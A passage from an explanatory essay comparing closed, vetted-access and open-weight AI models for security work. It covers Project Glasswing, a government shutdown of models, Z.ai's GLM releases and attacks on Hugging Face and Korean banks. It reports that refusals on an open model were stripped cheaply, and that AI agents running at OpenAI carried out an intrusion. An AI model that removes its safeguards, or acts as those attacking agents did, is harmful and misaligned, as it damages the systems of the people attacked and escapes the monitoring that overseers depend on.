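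Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to keep putting low initial costs ahead of security. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the aim as sparing American companies a choice between "expensive or proprietary" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Most of their objections therefore concern who supplies the model, and a good American open-weight model would answer them without taking control away from users.

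### Special access

Vetted users can also get a strong closed model with fewer refusals. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI similarly offers GPT-6 Cyber to vetted users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

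Registration gives the provider the information that a log of attack commands lacks. In the invented example, if the provider had already vetted 6,000 of the 9,900 defenders and let all their requests through, it would block 3,705 defenders instead of 9,405. It would still stop 95 attackers, as long as none of them had passed the vetting.

The provider decides who qualifies, and organisations that defend important software have the best case. A small company with no security team may not think of applying until someone attacks it, which is too late if vetting takes more than a few days. The attack on Hugging Face spread through its systems over a single weekend.

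| Option | Capability | Refusals on security work | Who handles the data | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on general sale | At or near the frontier | Common enough to stop Hugging Face's analysis | The user and the provider | The provider or a government |
| Closed model with special access | At the frontier, sometimes ahead of what is on sale | Fewer | The user and the provider | The provider or a government |
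| Open-weight model on the user's machines | Some months behind | Often few, and the user can remove more | Only the user | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

Special access gives users more freedom for particular work, but the company keeps control and a government can also intervene, as the US government did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (goniomma.pages.dev, 2026) summarises WIRED reporting that links the shutdown to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had access to Mythos through Glasswing and that US officials suspected of ties to China. That concern may have contributed to the shutdown, along with Amazon's discovery about Fable's safeguards. Whatever the cause, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

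Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the day after the restriction. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought the company was trying to take advantage of anger at Anthropic. Three days later Z.ai released the weights, after which neither it nor any government could switch off downloaded copies.

For its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai used special access only temporarily. It spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. This gave defenders a short head start but left the company with no control afterwards.

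### The case against user control

Attackers have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face, and no developer can monitor or switch off their private copies. But Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues in newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that open models help prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. The sudden loss of Fable in June strengthens her argument, but it doesn't make a dangerous open model safer.

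Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap. The House report cites an assessment in which GLM-5.3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Studies of other uncensored derivatives suggest that the altered model would keep most of its ability.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. An attacker might therefore be able to get most of the hacking ability that Anthropic had kept off general sale, without anyone monitoring its use, for a few thousand dollars plus the cost of running the model.

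There is less evidence that this has caused serious harm. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, and Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A surge in disclosures could partly be good news, since defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws.

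The committees give a more worrying example from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models for serious attacks, though the attacker might have succeeded with a different model.

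The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak reassurance, because a private copy sends no records to its developer. Even with a log of 17,000 actions, Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it. The attackers were closed models running inside OpenAI, so closed weights don't guarantee control. But because OpenAI had the agents' records, Wijk and colleagues could examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to learn what the agents did and why. If the attack had come from a private copy of GLM-5.2, investigators would probably have had only the traces left on Hugging Face's machines.
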